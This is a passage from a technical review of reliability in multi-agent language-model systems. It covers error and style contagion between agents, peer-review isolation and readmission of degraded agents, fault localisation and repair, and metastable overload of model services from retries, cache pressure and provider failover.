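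In chains of three agents, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the last. Between one agent and the next, 55% of the tracked claims became correct or less wrong, while 7% became worse. Another 15% disappeared or were corrected unnecessarily. This may help explain why factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, even as unsupported content declined.

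Much of the improvement may come from the choice of models rather than from correction by successive agents. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always came first in these chains, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, and LLaMA had the lowest score for unsupported content.

A separate comparison varied the order of the agents. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it came last and 0.42 when it came first (lower is better), so seeing earlier answers seemed to help, but by less than the headline figures suggest. A single agent that could look up documents had a factual accuracy of 0.815, higher than the chain's.

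### Preferences instead of facts

Agents can also influence one another's habits. *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) used three copies of a DeepSeek model that judged one another's answers. One had instructions to prefer step-by-step reasoning, another to prefer evidence, and the third had neutral instructions. After each judgement, the judged agent became more likely to use the winning style and less likely to use the losing one.

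Liu measured how far an agent's mix of styles moved after 20 rounds with one evaluator, relative to where it started. The average shift was about 0.2. Multiplying the shifts along a chain of three evaluations gave about 0.013, which Liu interprets to mean that a preference almost disappears. When all three agents judged each other, their choices became more concentrated on a few styles.

The evidence for contagion is weak. Evaluators that chose winners by tossing a coin produced an average shift of 0.134, compared with 0.202 for the real evaluators. With so few pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The measure also shows how far an agent moved but not in which direction, so a large shift need not be towards the evaluator's preference. In the fully linked team, the diversity of styles fell by only about 1% of its maximum.

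Liu also reports a spectral radius above one as a sign of amplification, but any positive influence between agents would produce this result, because the matrix includes a one for each agent's influence on itself. An operator who counted an agent's own persistence as part of the spread would have the same problem.

When a committee of three evaluators voted on each winner, the shift was 69% smaller on average than with a single evaluator. Liu attributes the reduction to averaging rather than diversity, because the evaluators had nearly identical preferences.

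### Hubs, density and hierarchy

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared team structures most directly, in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models, and made agents faulty either by rewriting an agent's role so that it made mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat teams without a leader and 23.7% in one-way chains.

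They attribute the strength of hierarchies to an agent at the top that receives several versions of the same answer and can detect when one is different. Xie and colleagues found that an error at the top of a star reaches everyone. These findings are compatible because most agents in a hierarchy are not at the top. In the LangGraph team, which has one supervisor and three workers, an error equally likely to start with any agent would have an average adoption rate of about 32%, but an error that started with the supervisor would still have a rate of 100%. A hierarchy protects against ordinary mistakes by workers but concentrates the risk in the top agent, so that agent should be checked most carefully.

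This also qualifies the theoretical advice from Niu and colleagues to spread links evenly. Their calculation assumes that all agents are equally likely to accept a claim. A supervisor that is harder to persuade than the workers can filter what passes between them, and an evenly linked team has no agent in that position.

Results conflict more for chains than for any other structure. The middle column of the table is an interpretation, since no experiment varied this factor on its own.

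| Experiment | Grounds for rejecting the error | Result in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, codeword | None | Reached 92% of agents |
| Xie and colleagues, outdated notice | Few | Reached 89% to 100% of agents |
| Huang, Zhou and colleagues, faulty agent | Some, but no second version of the work | Largest loss of the three structures |
| Jamshidi and colleagues, models' own errors | General knowledge and the original question | Unsupported content fell by about a third |

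These results may mean that agents in a chain pass on errors they can't check but correct some of the others. At the support desk, a later agent might correct a wrong statement about how kettles work, but would probably repeat a wrong order number. If so, giving each agent access to the original records may help more than rearranging the team.

The effect of density also depends on whether extra links bring extra traffic, as in the test by Niu and colleagues, or share a fixed amount. In the codeword test, β was 0.92 per link in the chain, where each agent reads one other, and 0.37 in the mesh, where it reads four. If the four messages had competed for a fixed amount of attention, β might have fallen to about 0.23. The measured 0.37 lies between that and the 0.92 expected with no competition. This comparison is rough, since the two arrangements differ in other ways, but it suggests that neither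 of the theory's assumptions about message budgets is quite right for real agents.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) compared teams of language-model agents with teams of traditional agents when some members were faulty or gave false information. The language-model teams were more reliable in several arrangements. The paper also proposes giving more weight to agents with higher measured confidence, which helps only if that measure is low when an agent is wrong.

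### From six agents to six thousand

In a fully linked team of five, a claim can reach everyone in one round, so these experiments can't show whether it grows from one generation to the next. They also can't locate a threshold. If the number of agents that each affected agent misleads follows a Poisson distribution, distinguishing an average of 0.9 (below the threshold) from 1.1 (above it) requires observing roughly 400 affected agents.

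Small samples can also miss the rare runs in which a team stops an error. If an error reaches the whole team in all 20 runs, the true rate could still be as low as about 86%, at 95% confidence. This uncertainty hardly matters for a team of five, but at a rate of 86%, an error would get through ten such steps in a row only 22% of the time.

The tasks leave out much of what makes a deployment dangerous. Question-answering teams start afresh after each task, so the tests don't cover lasting errors, such as a false note in a support desk's memory store that misleads agents for weeks. The links between agents also stay fixed in these tests, but an orchestrator under heavy load may send work to agents that have never worked together. Wrong answers in a test have no consequences, so the results can't show whether agents become more careful before an irreversible payment. Most of the teams ran on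 one model, so the results are limited evidence about teams that mix models.

Besides carrying false claims, messages can arrive late, twice or not at all. *When Messages Go Wrong* focuses on communication faults and describes an earlier project, MAS-FIRE, that includes them in a wider classification of failures in agent teams. Yu and colleagues list MAS-FIRE among the works that plant faults, compare structures and test recovery.

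Planted-error tests also don't measure how often errors occur. Suppose one team makes a serious mistake in one task out of 100 and passes it to half its agents, while another makes one in 1,000 and passes it to all of them. The second team has a fifth as many affected agents per task, although it would look twice as bad in a planted-error test. The error rate has to come from records of runs without planted errors.

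Operators could fill some of the gap by planting a harmless codeword in a copy of a large fleet and counting where it appears. This would be easy to do, and it would show where messages travel and which agents repeat what they read. To learn what the agents believe, operators would need to repeat the test with false but checkable claims.

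## Experiments on isolating, repairing and readmitting agents

A few experiments from 2025 and 2026 test recovery as well as the spread of errors. They examine what happens when a team isolates a degraded agent, repairs it or readmits it.

### Review by neighbours

*MeshHeal* describes a team without an orchestrator, in which neighbouring agents check each other's work for gray failures. The main test used six agents. Every task needed two abilities, such as calculation and reasoning about figures, and no agent had both, so each task required at least two agents.

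When an agent finishes its part, a neighbour with the same ability scores the work three times on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system takes the median. Work that scores above 0.40 normally goes on to the next agent. If the score is 0.40 or lower, two reviewers form a committee. They score the work separately, read each other's explanations and score it again. If their final average is still 0.40 or lower, both write corrections, and one reviewer combines these into a replacement. The low score still counts against the agent that did the original work.

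A committee also meets when the three initial scores have a standard deviation of at least 0.55. The highest possible standard deviation for three such scores is about 0.58, so this rule adds only cases where two scores are close to 1 and the third is close to 0.

The reviewers distinguished well between healthy and degraded agents, giving them average scores of 0.89 and 0.08 respectively. The correction step fixed 15 of the 32 wrong final answers that reached it and made one of 32 right answers wrong. On one benchmark, removing the correction step lowered accuracy from 0.900 to 0.844 while two agents were degraded.

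### From a bad answer to isolation

One low score may be bad luck, so the system compares each agent with its peers over several tasks. An agent's shortfall on a task is the average recent score of its healthy neighbours on the same kind of work, minus its own score. The system averages the last eight shortfalls, calls the result x, and calculates

z = (x − m) / max(m − p, 0.10).

Here m is the median of the neighbours' average shortfalls and p is their 25th percentile. The denominator measures how much healthy agents normally differ, and its minimum of 0.10 keeps tiny differences from looking large.

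| State | What the agent does | How it enters this state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ordinary work | It starts here, or z falls below 1.2 while it is watched |
| Watched | Ordinary work, all of it reviewed by a committee | z reaches 1.2, or falls below 2 while it is isolated |
| Isolated | Passes messages on and does occasional trial tasks | z reaches 2 on two updates in a row |

The system needs at least three comparable results before it changes an agent's state. If all the work is of one kind, the healthy neighbours average 0.89 with little variation, and an agent's scores drop to 0.08, each bad result adds about 0.10 to the agent's average shortfall and about 1 to z. The third bad result therefore isolates the agent. In the tests, isolation took an average of 8 tasks for one degraded agent and 12.4 for the other. A typical task involved two of the six agents, so these averages correspond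 to about three or four results from the degraded agent.

The researchers compared this rule with two simpler ones on two pairs of models. One is a fixed threshold that uses only an agent's own scores. The other, a standard method called CUSUM, adds up an agent's low scores over time.

| Rule | GPT-OSS-120B, degraded to Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.3-70B, degraded to Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Isolated all 4 healthy agents | No mistakes |
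| Running total | Isolated 2 of 4 healthy agents | Missed 1 of 2 degraded agents |
| Comparison with peers | No mistakes | No mistakes |

In the first pairing, the fixed threshold isolated all six agents, including the two degraded ones. Comparing each agent with its peers avoids this because a harsh reviewer or a hard type of task lowers everyone's scores. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from six agents and two pairs of models, and the researchers chose the thresholds by experiment.

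Because the method compares each agent with its peers, it can't detect a common shock. If a bad update makes every agent worse, none of them falls behind its peers, and the reviewers get worse too. The tests didn't cover this case, since two of the three agents with each affected ability always stayed healthy. The system also leaves an agent's state unchanged when there is no normal neighbour to compare the agent with, so it can't isolate the last normal agent with a given ability, however bad that agent becomes.

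The degradation in the main test was also severe. On one set of reasoning questions, the weak model got about 20% right and the strong one more than 80%. The refunds agent in the earlier stop-or-continue example was much less degraded, erring on 20% of tasks instead of 2%. If reviewers scored right answers 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, its average shortfall would be about 0.14 and its z at most about 1.4. The system would tend to watch this agent and might isolate it only after an unlucky run of errors.

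### Accuracy and cost

The main comparison ran 252 tasks with healthy agents and then 252 with two degraded ones, on three benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy, all healthy | Accuracy, two degraded | Tokens per task, two degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review with isolation | 0.831 | 0.839 | 51,000 |
| Symphony: parallel plans and a vote | 0.827 | 0.807 | 115,000 |
| SAC: three teams that filter answers and vote | 0.822 | 0.746 | 178,000 |
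| RAPS: work goes to agents with good reputations | 0.800 | 0.653 | 48,000 |
| AgentNet: routes adapt to past results | 0.729 | 0.557 | 43,000 |
| AutoGen: one central manager | 0.787 | 0.424 | 15,000 |

The token saving is better supported than the accuracy gain. With the two Llama models, Symphony was slightly more accurate (0.786 against 0.782) but used nearly twice as many tokens. AutoGen's result reflects the set-up, because the researchers made one of the two degraded agents its manager, and every task passed through that agent.

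*MeshHeal* also reports tests with 96, 288 and 576 agents, a third of them degraded. The system isolated every degraded agent. With 576 agents, it was about as accurate in a sparse network (0.814) as in a fully linked one (0.808), with less than 1% of the links. However, the researchers placed each ability within three steps of every agent and gave every degraded agent two healthy neighbours with the same ability. A large failure could remove those neighbours.

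### Trial tasks and the slow return

An isolated agent does no ordinary work, so the system gives it trial tasks to test whether it has recovered. Once ten tasks have passed since its isolation or last trial, a neighbour sends it the next suitable real task, and a committee reviews the result before anyone uses it. When z falls below 2, the agent returns to ordinary work as a watched agent. It becomes normal when a later update brings z below 1.2.

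The researchers ran 630 mathematics tasks in five equal phases. All the agents were healthy in the first phase, one was degraded in the second, and two were degraded in the third. The researchers restored the first agent for the fourth phase and the second for the fifth. The two agents took an average of 46 and 45 tasks to return to normal, about four to six times as long as it had taken to isolate them. Apart from trials, both stayed isolated until they had recovered.

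Return is slower partly because an isolated agent is tested less often. A normal agent works on about every third task, but an isolated one gets a trial on at most every tenth. Old scores also delay its return. In the simplified example above, three bad results are enough to isolate an agent, but after a long degradation its record holds eight, and it needs seven good trials, or about 70 tasks, to bring z below 2. The measured return was faster, probably because the system keeps a separate record for each kind of task, and a good update in any one record can end the isolation.

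That shortcut has a risk. A refunds agent isolated for mistakes with foreign currency could return because it handled ordinary refunds well.

Some delay before readmitting an agent is useful because, as with circuit breakers, one successful trial is weak evidence of recovery. Four successes in a row are stronger evidence, since an agent that gets one task in five wrong would achieve this only 41% of the time.

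In the five-phase test, two systems without trials did not regain their accuracy. RAPS fell from 0.722 before any agent was degraded to 0.524 after the researchers had restored both degraded agents, and AgentNet fell from 0.794 to 0.563. This fits the argument that a team that avoids an agent never learns that the agent has recovered. Symphony recovered fully without isolating any agent. Over all the tasks after the first degradation, it was almost as accurate as the system with trials (0.806 against 0.812), but it again used about twice as many tokens.

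A slow return does more harm when many agents recover together. Suppose an operator reverses a faulty tool update, and a third of a fleet is healthy again within a minute. Until the trials are over, the fleet has only two thirds of its capacity. If it needs 80% to keep up with demand, its queue keeps growing even though every agent works. Each trial also takes seven review calls from healthy agents, three for the initial score and four for the committee. The researchers didn't test this case, since their two agents recovered 126 tasks apart.

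In a sparse network, an isolated agent would also have to wait if all its neighbours with the same ability were isolated, because there would be no agent to compare it with until one of them returned. Readmission would then spread outwards from the healthy part of the network, much like repair in the model of Di Muro and colleagues. An operator who knows that one fix repaired many agents could shorten the wait by testing a few of them thoroughly and readmitting the rest as watched agents, a few at a time.

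### Choosing which agent to repair

Isolating a faulty agent depends on a healthy one being able to take over. If none can, someone has to find and repair the faulty agent, which is difficult because the agent with the worst output may only be showing the effects of a fault in another.

Yu and colleagues tested a way to tell the two apart, using REPA, their method for predicting how errors spread. For each agent, it calculates

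unexplained decline = own decline − Σ (weight × decline of each agent it reads),

with negative values set to zero. Earlier runs supply the weights. Suppose a research agent returns only the word "unavailable", and a writing agent that depends on it therefore produces nothing useful either. Both have declined by 1. If the weight between them is 0.9, the unexplained decline is 1 for the research agent and 0.1 for the writing agent, so the research agent is the one to repair.

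The researchers disabled one or two agents in six kinds of team by telling them to return only a placeholder. Each repair method could then restore one agent's original instructions. Restoring the agent REPA chose raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, compared with 0.32 for a healthy team.

REPA did better than restoring a random agent, the last agent, or the agent whose output had changed most. A random choice often misses the fault, and restoring the last agent works only if the fault is there. Restoring the agent with the largest change is more sensible, but a fault in another agent can cause that change. In a separate test, REPA found the source of the fault 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that used only each agent's own change.

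A live system would be harder to repair. A placeholder is much easier to recognise than a plausible wrong answer, and restoring the original instructions fully repaired each disabled agent. REPA also compared every faulty run with a healthy run on the same question, which an operator may not have. The healthy team got only a third of the questions right, so there was little accuracy to lose or regain.

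### Matching the repair to the cause

Restoring an agent's instructions won't help if the fault is in a tool or in the information the agent received. Suresh Babu and Agrawal's 2026 self-healing orchestrator therefore uses a table that links each likely cause to a repair. Its tests included runs with at least one planted fault.

| Fault | Repair | Success with matched repair | Best other method |
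|---|---|---|---|
| Stale information | Fetch it again or use another source | 100% | 79% |
| Contradictory evidence | Check an independent source | 100% | 86% |
| Partial response | Ask for a complete one or use another tool | 90% | 61% |
| Tool too slow | Try again after a pause, or use a substitute | 79% | 63% |
| Tool unavailable | Use a substitute or plan around it | 75% | 64% |

The orchestrator tries local repairs that use few resources before it replans the task. A repair budget limits the number of retries, new plans, substitute tools and calls to a stronger model, as well as total time and cost. Failed repairs also count against the budget. When it runs out, the orchestrator gives a partial answer with a warning, asks a person or stops.

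After each repair, a checker tests whether the result is valid and whether the evidence supports it. If the checker rejects the result, the orchestrator diagnoses the rejection as a new fault. When tools returned plausible but wrong results, methods without a checker passed on wrong answers in 13% to 18% of completed tasks.

Diagnosis accounts for much of the benefit. Without it, the success rate across all runs in which faults could occur fell from 99.3% to 95.7%. But simple retrying reached 99.2% when allowed five attempts per task.

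These figures come from fixed programs that stood in for a language model. In 90 further runs with a live model, all three recovery methods completed every task, so those runs didn't show whether one method works better than another. The causes of failures may also be harder to identify in practice. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, found that language models acting as judges often agreed on whether a run had succeeded but disagreed about the type of failure. A wrong diagnosis would lead to using the wrong row of the table.

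### Repairs and lucky reruns

A repair can also appear to work just because the second attempt happened to go differently. To separate the effect of a repair from chance, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, recorded 536 failed runs of agent teams on web tasks. When they tested a repair at a particular step, they replayed the recorded results up to that step and ran the team live only from there.

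| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Restart the task with advice from a critic | 3 | 3.7% |
| Restart the task without advice | 3 | 6.9% |
| Intervene at a step with visible symptoms | 1 | 20.2% |

The symptoms included repeating the same action and ignoring an unresolved error. This method also told the agent what to correct, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right step. Still, the ranking matches the REPA test, in which a targeted repair also did better than a random one or one at the end.

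The size of the benefit differs greatly, however. REPA nearly restored healthy performance, while the best method here repaired only one failure in five. Planted faults have a known remedy, but a team that fails on its own may be unable to do the task.

Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. In another case, a team that had failed to find records of snow in Chicago on New Year's Eve gave the accepted answer on a rerun, but it still had no records and relied on general knowledge. *DoVer* (2025) investigates failures more strictly by changing the suspected step, replaying the run and checking whether the outcome improves.

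A system may detect a fault without repairing it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyzed 95 failed runs and found that in a third of them, some part of the system had detected the problem, but the response never removed the faulty information.

### A test of restoration order

These experiments don't compare restoration orders. The degraded agents in *MeshHeal* recovered on a fixed schedule, and the REPA test allowed only one repair. A direct comparison could use a copy of the support desk with invented customers and pretend payments.

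The researchers would damage five components by switching the orchestrator, the refunds agent, the orders agent and the checking agent to a weaker model, and putting false notes in the memory store. All five would keep running, because if they stopped completely, their prerequisites would largely determine the best repair order and the experiment would teach less. The researchers would then send 100 customer messages with known answers and complete one repair after every 20. They would send another 50 to check for lasting damage.

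Five repairs can be done in 120 different orders, few enough to run them all. For any two components, 60 orders repair one first and 60 repair the other first, which gives 6,000 messages in each group during the repairs. If the messages were independent, about 1,100 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 80% accuracy. Messages in the same run share a history, so they are not independent, and the extra messages help compensate for this.

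*OptAgent* (2026) gives some reason to expect that repairing the orchestrator first would work well. It tested 25 combinations of larger and smaller models in a system for managing buildings and found that accuracy depended mainly on the orchestrator's model. But those systems were stable, so the result is only weak evidence about recovery.

The best time to clean the memory store is less obvious. If the researchers clean it first, agents that are still degraded may write new false notes, but if they clean it last, repaired agents will read the old false notes until the cleaning is done. Changing the test to block new notes until the agents are repaired might avoid both problems.

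The results should list unanswered messages, wrong answers and wrong payments separately, because the best restoration order may depend on how much harm each does. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) divides recovery time into the time to detect a fault, choose a response and carry it out, but its formal definition starts at detection and so would leave out the delay caused by a slow detector. This test should measure recovery time from when the researchers cause the damage. They would also need to run a healthy team and an unrepaired one on the same messages several times, to measure how much results vary by chance.

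A harder version would give the operator only alarms, without a list of the damage. The researchers could then compare three rules for what to repair first, which are the component with the largest unexplained decline, the component with the largest total decline, and always the orchestrator. They could also compare readmitting agents immediately with giving them trial tasks first.

Experiments could also add a new fault halfway through the repairs. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for repairing AI-generated workflows, includes a proof that such a fault needs no special method. The system can add it to the list of problems and start again from the last confirmed state, as long as the unfinished repair has not yet changed anything. A refund paid during the repair would break that condition, so some of the new faults should arrive just after a payment.

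## Tests of why overloaded model services stay down

A model service can stay overloaded long after a surge has ended, even though no part of it is broken. Engineers call this a metastable failure. It needs a trigger, such as a few minutes of heavy demand, and a loop that keeps the overload going. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a collection of 22 such failures at 11 organisations, more than half of them sustained by retries. Agents that share a model service are exposed to the retry loop and to another that comes from their long conversations.

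### How retries use up the spare capacity

Suppose a model service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. Clients give up after ten seconds, but their requests stay in the queue, which the service processes in order of arrival. A brief surge leaves 3,000 requests waiting. That is 30 seconds of work, so every new request times out. If no client retried, the spare capacity of 20 requests a second would shrink the queue to 1,000 in 100 seconds, and new requests would again get answers in time.

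With retries, however, 80 new requests a second become 80 × (1 + r) attempts a second while every attempt times out, where r is the average number of retries per request.

| Retries per new request | Total demand per second | What happens to the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | Short enough after 100 seconds |
| 0.1 | 88 | Short enough after about 170 seconds |
| 0.2 | 96 | Short enough after 500 seconds |
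| 0.25 | 100 | Never shrinks |
| 1 | 160 | Grows by 60 requests a second |
| 3 | 320 | Grows by 220 requests a second |

OpenAI's Python library retries twice by default, which would bring demand to 240.

With three retries, the operator could end the overload by raising capacity above 320 requests a second or by cutting new requests below 25 a second, because 25 new requests with four attempts each make 100 requests. Between 25 and 100 new requests a second, the service can run normally or stay overloaded, depending on whether a surge has filled its queue.

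### What the formal models predict

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) models a service that handles ten requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds and retry up to three times. In a simulation, arrivals rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds, and the queue was still full 600 seconds after arrivals returned to normal.

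The mathematical model tracks the number of queued requests and the number of timed-out requests waiting to be retried, and calculates whether each is likely to grow or shrink. Both tend to shrink when the queue is short and grow once it reaches about 65 requests. Working through 90 requests would take nine seconds on average, so the tipping point comes somewhat before the average wait reaches the timeout.

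The expected time to recover from a full queue rises sharply once the queue can hold more than about 75 requests. Without retries there is no tipping point, and a full queue empties in a time proportional to its length. Even with retries, the service in the model always recovers eventually, but recovery can take far longer than the surge lasted.

In the simulation, cutting arrivals to eight a second after the surge led to a quick recovery. The queue reached only about 100 requests, so waits were close to the nine-second limit and some requests still succeeded. In the worst case calculated above, eight arrivals a second would be too many, because three retries each could turn them into 32 attempts. A service with a much longer queue would probably need a deeper cut.

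In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove, under the assumptions of their model, that a metastable failure requires a cycle in which each part tries to correct its own problem and makes another part's problem worse. For example, clients still waiting for answers retry, which lengthens the queue. The service then spends its time on retries of requests it has already answered, so other clients wait longer and retry too.

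Such a cycle is necessary but not sufficient to keep a service down, because the order in which the system does its work determines whether the cycle sustains itself. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the standard response, refusing client requests, doesn't address this order. They recommend progressively longer waits between retries or, better, handling new requests before retries. In the example with 100 requests a second, the service would then answer all 80 new requests in time and use its remaining capacity for retries. The service would need to recognise retries, which is feasible in at least one common case, since Zhang and Wang found that OpenAI's Python library labels each retry with a count.

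A metastable failure can occur without a growing queue. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a large gaming platform where a program kept a minimum number of servers active. After some servers crashed, the others became so busy that they missed their regular health signals. The program put them to sleep and woke replacements, but waking took longer than going to sleep, so the few servers still active became overloaded and missed their signals too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

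An orchestrator that isolates slow agents could create the same cycle. The proposed fix is to delay each sleep command by more than the time a replacement needs to wake plus the time allowed for a missing signal. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that this works in a simplified model of the platform, which is weaker evidence than a trial on the real platform.

### Work left behind by clients that gave up

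Zhang and Wang tested the retry loop on real hardware by running vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, on one H100 processor. Each call had a prompt of about 12,000 tokens. The call rate started at 60% of capacity, rose to 270% for 107 seconds, and then returned to 60% for 12 minutes. Clients gave up on a call after 120 seconds and retried it up to three times.

An engine may keep computing answers for clients that have left, so the obvious remedy is to cancel that work. The table shows what happened to calls to Qwen2.5-7B that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge. A call counted as delivered if its full answer arrived within 14 minutes.

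| Retries | Cancellation | Calls delivered | Service recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 72% to 75% | After 8 to 9 minutes |
| Off | On | 89% to 91% | After 6 minutes |
| On | Off | None | No |
| On | On | 13% to 15% | No |

Two other models also recovered only with retries off. With retries and cancellation both on, they delivered 28% to 38% of the calls.

Cancellation failed because each cancelled attempt led to a retry, which joined the back of the queue. The queue held about 120 seconds' worth of attempts, so a retry typically reached the front less than half a second before its timeout. The engine started processing the prompt, then cancelled again. Between 79% and 85% of the prompt tokens the engine computed belonged to attempts it later cancelled.

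An operator might not notice this waste. vLLM's standard counter adds a prompt only when the first token of the answer appears, and it left out a third to half of the prompt work. A program that added or removed servers according to this counter would have underestimated how busy the engine was.

Whether a model stayed down depended mainly on the size of the surge relative to the 120-second timeout. All three models recovered from a surge that left 54 seconds of work, and all three stayed down after one that left 182 seconds. With 107 seconds of work, close to the timeout, one model stayed down and two recovered. If clients waited ten minutes before timing out, it would therefore take a much larger surge to start the same loop.

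Four controls restored service with Qwen2.5-7B. They differed most in how many of the calls made during the surge eventually got an answer.

| Control | Surge calls delivered |
|---|---|
| Allow at most one retry for every ten first attempts | 51% to 54% |
| Attach each retry to the attempt already running | All, nearly half of them late |
| Limit the engine's queue to 100 | 41% |
| Limit unfinished attempts to 100 outside the engine, cancel abandoned ones and serve the newest first | 93% to 94% |

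With no control, clients received answers to about half of the surge calls, so the retry limit restored the service but did not save the calls already in trouble. Attaching a retry to the client's earlier attempt adds no work, because the client receives the answer to that attempt. This fails if the engine cancels the earlier attempt immediately, because the retry then has nothing to join. Delaying cancellation by ten seconds, longer than clients waited before retrying, restored service again.

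Serving the newest attempts first works because they have the most time left before their timeout. With the same limit of 100, serving the oldest first did not restore service, even when a program refused attempts it predicted would finish too late.

The choice also depends on the agent's task. The retry limit combined with cancellation delivered more than 99% of later calls within two minutes but only about half of the surge calls. Attaching retries with delayed cancellation delivered every surge call but only about 89% of later calls within two minutes. An agent halfway through a refund needs every answer, while an agent that sends satisfaction surveys can do without some.

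These are controlled comparisons on a real engine, but they used synthetic prompts, one type of processor and only a few runs of each setting. In Zhang and Wang's tests, new calls also arrived regardless of how slowly earlier ones finished, whereas real agents wait for an answer before they take the next step.

### When agents lose their cached context

That waiting creates its own feedback loop, even without retries. An agent sends its whole conversation again with every call, and the service caches its earlier calculations so that it processes only the new text. If many agents are active, their conversations no longer fit in the cache, and the service must recompute what it has discarded. This slows every call, so agents stay active longer while new ones keep arriving, and more conversations compete for the cache.

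In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replayed 216 recorded agent sessions from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands. The median prompt had 25,600 tokens, and 98% of the tokens were repeated from the previous call. They ran a program called SGLang on two H100 processors, one to read prompts and one to generate answers. An average of 3.3 new sessions started each minute.

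The service recovered within 20 minutes after a ten-minute surge of 33%, but it kept getting worse after a surge of 100%. The share of prompt text found in the cache fell from 95% to 27%, and the median wait for the first token rose from about 0.2 seconds to about 60 seconds. Only 17 of the sessions that started in the following hour finished at an acceptable speed, 88% fewer than the 138 that did so without the surge. Before the surge, the processor that reads prompts had been using only a twelfth of its capacity, so an ordinary load monitor would have given no warning.

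To find out what kept the failure going, Lu and colleagues ran another test with a ten-minute burst of short sessions at four times the usual rate. When the burst ended, about 110 sessions were active, 65 of them from the burst. Terminating those 65 restored service within two minutes. When the researchers instead let them finish, ordinary sessions kept accumulating even after the last burst session had ended.

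They describe the balance with the equation

dN/dt = λ − D(N),

where N is the number of active sessions, λ is the rate at which new ones start and D(N) is the rate at which they finish. D rises with N at first, because more sessions are making progress, and falls once their conversations no longer fit in the cache. In the tests, the share found in the cache dropped sharply when the conversations added up to about twice the cache's size. If λ lies between the lowest finishing rate after a collapse and the highest rate before it, a large enough surge can trap the service. This is the equivalent of the range from 25 to 100 requests a second in the retry example.

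For a service to recover from a surge, arrivals may have to fall well below their normal rate. In simulations of a larger system, new sessions normally started at half the rate that would overload the service without a surge. After a surge of 300%, a system with extra cache always recovered if arrivals fell to 20% of the overload rate, but at 30% it failed to recover in two runs out of three. Without the extra cache, arrivals had to fall to 10%.

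The cache also recovers slowly. In the simulation, a collapsed service found only 26% to 37% of prompt text in its cache, while a healthy service with a similar amount of conversation to store found 81% to 93%. Similarly, the coupled superconducting films had to cool well below the temperature at which they had failed before they recovered.

Adding cache before a surge reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. With a much larger cache, one simulated system could survive a 100% surge at loads of up to 19.5 sessions a minute, compared with 9 before. Above that load, a surge could still trap the service in overload or exhaust the memory used to generate answers.

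Lu and colleagues therefore designed BASIN, a program that controls which sessions may start. It predicts how long each conversation will become and reserves cache space for it. If there isn't enough space, new sessions wait, and small ones tend to start first. BASIN also borrows idle memory from the processors that generate answers, and it refuses some sessions if demand stays too high. When the load falls, it raises its admission limit gradually so that the waiting sessions don't all start at once.

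On four H200 processors, a simpler prototype that admitted sessions in order of arrival completed 2.35 to 3.59 times as many acceptably fast sessions as a standard system with extra cache. It beat the best rival by 20% to 70%. On the two-processor H100 system, where the cache wasn't the main limit, it had almost no advantage. The full BASIN design ran only in simulation, where it also rescued an already trapped service. The service completed 99.9% of its sessions, compared with 36% without BASIN, but clearing the backlog took about two hours.

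Other researchers found the same collapse at about the same time. *Inside the Trap* (2026) describes recovery experiments that predate the paper by Lu and colleagues. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) reports that suspending work already admitted ends the degraded state far more reliably than refusing new work. This fits the test in which ending sessions brought a fast recovery, because refusing new sessions leaves the existing ones competing for the cache.

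### Moving to a second provider

An operator can also respond to a failed model service by moving its agents to another provider. Pandey and Singh (2026) tested this in *ContinuityBench* with 100 simultaneous conversations. In an early trial, all 100 moved at once to a backup provider that allowed only 15 requests a minute. The clients it refused all waited exactly two seconds and then retried at the same moment.

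At that pace, 100 clients send 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit. Pandey and Singh report that the storm locked them out of the backup and crashed the program switching providers. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), their catalogue of faults in such programs, includes the same storm but puts permanent failures at 25% of requests, so how much damage it did is unclear.

Their remedy is to wait

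min(30, 2^a + u) seconds

before each retry, where a counts the attempts from zero and u is a random number between 0 and 1. The waits start at one to two seconds and roughly double each time, so each client sends fewer requests. The random part keeps the clients from all returning at the same instant. Its effect is small at first, because all 100 first retries still fall within a single second.

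Randomised waiting does not increase capacity. At 15 requests a minute, serving 100 clients takes more than six minutes however they time their attempts. The test programs made at most five attempts, which this formula would use up within about half a minute, so most of the 100 clients would give up before being served. If they all kept trying every 30 seconds, they would still send 200 requests a minute. With such a low limit, a shared queue that releases 15 requests a minute would work better.

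Pandey and Singh's later run, which completed 750 transfers, used a different backup provider, so it doesn't show that randomised waiting is enough under a limit of 15 requests a minute. For *Failure Atlas*, they also compared randomised and fixed waiting on a simulated provider with that limit. They report that only randomised waiting succeeded, but they give no success rate. They recommend a circuit breaker shared by all clients, but they did not test one.

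The switching program also has to forward an agent's full conversation history to the new provider. When it did, the new provider recalled a fact from earlier in the conversation in 744 of 750 cases, compared with none when it forwarded only the latest message. An early version stored all the histories in one shared place and mixed them up when 100 conversations were running. This cut the success rate to about 28%, although every request still returned a normal success code.

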